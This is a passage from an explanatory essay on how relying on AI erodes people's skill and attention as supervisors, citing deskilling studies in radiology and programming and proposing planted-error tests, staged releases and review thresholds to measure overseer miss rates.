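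No comparable study exists for radiologists. A review of clinical AI, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish work. The radiologists at one US health system who came to reject fewer of the software's flags may or may not still be able to find a clot without help. Readers in British breast screening already take test sets twice a year, so researchers could test for deskilling by comparing readers whose clinics adopt AI with readers whose clinics don't, provided that everyone takes the tests without AI.

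### Developers who never learn the skill

People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill that supervision requires. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the research. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and why. The developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned.

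How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% |
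| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who scored better may have been people who would have learned more anyway. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, which took at most 35 minutes, so it didn't measure what happens over a career. The assistant only answered questions in a chat window, though, and an agent that writes and runs the code itself leaves its user even less to practise on.

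In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone. People also asked more often when help was cheaper. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests. Users whose practice looked more AI-assisted generally improved more slowly, but this wasn't true of those who had qualified for elite contests. One explanation is that contests held without AI select people who use it to learn instead of to avoid learning. An employer could similarly require reviewers to pass a debugging test without AI before they approve an agent's code.

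### Changes that improve supervision

Deployment can also improve supervision. If the inattentive share in the example fell from 10% to 5% while the AI's errors halved, harm would fall by 65% instead of rising by 10%. Feedback seemed to help the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*, so if a maker shows people what they missed, their supervision may improve as they use the system. Reminders changed the Autopilot drivers' behaviour within weeks. IIHS concludes that escalating reminders are very effective at changing what drivers do, and that the remaining problem is making sure the new behaviour is attentive.

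A maker can also limit the effect of users' old habits. Anthropic's automatic mode sets aside users' broadest permission rules, so commands they had approved in advance still go through the automatic check. The old rules apply again if the user leaves that mode. In the Norwegian trial, the least experienced doctors gained most while they had the AI, so newcomers can benefit from a system even when they supervise it less well than experts.

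### Measuring supervision again after release

A maker could separate the routes by planting the same kinds of error in the output reviewed by people who joined at different times. Suppose people who joined at launch miss 12.5% of the planted errors in their first month and 20% a year later, while people who join a year after launch miss 30% in their first month. The rise from 12.5% to 20% comes from a change in the same people, as long as the comparison leaves out anyone who stopped using the system. The difference between 12.5% and 30% comes from a change in who joins. If the two groups then do equal amounts of supervising, the average miss rate is 25%, twice the initial rate, which cancels the advantage of a version that makes half as many errors.

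The tester can tell lost attention from lost skill by giving some overseers a second set of errors and telling them to search for mistakes. Overseers who find errors only when told to look have stopped paying attention, while those who still can't find them need training.

A staged release would allow time to take these measurements and act on them. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) examines the trade-off in theory. A developer who never releases a model avoids changing the data but can't learn how people respond, while one who releases too eagerly can cause a shift too large to keep up with. Each stage should last long enough for habits to form, which took only weeks among the Volvo and Autopilot drivers. Tesla started with the highest-scoring drivers, which was cautious but revealed little about the rest. A company could instead admit a small random sample from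 every score band at each stage and watch the low-scoring drivers most closely.

The company and its regulator should agree in advance on a limit that triggers a review. In the example, harm returns to its old level when the average miss rate reaches 25%, so the limit should be lower, perhaps 20%. If the company plants 200 errors a month, each with a different overseer chosen in proportion to use, the limit is 40 misses. Overseers with a true miss rate of 12.5% would exceed it by chance in roughly one month in a thousand, while a true rate of 27.5% would put them over it about 99% of the time.

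Planting errors on public roads is too dangerous, so independent reviewers could instead watch random clips from the cabin camera, with the owners' consent, and record how often the driver was looking at the road. Random clips are better than the car's own warnings because drivers can't learn when the clips will be recorded.

Other changes could trigger a review before the miss rate changes, such as a doubling of users, a new price, or a jump in the share of developers with blanket permissions. The first response can be to pause new sign-ups, which stops different kinds of people from joining but doesn't address existing users' habits or skills.
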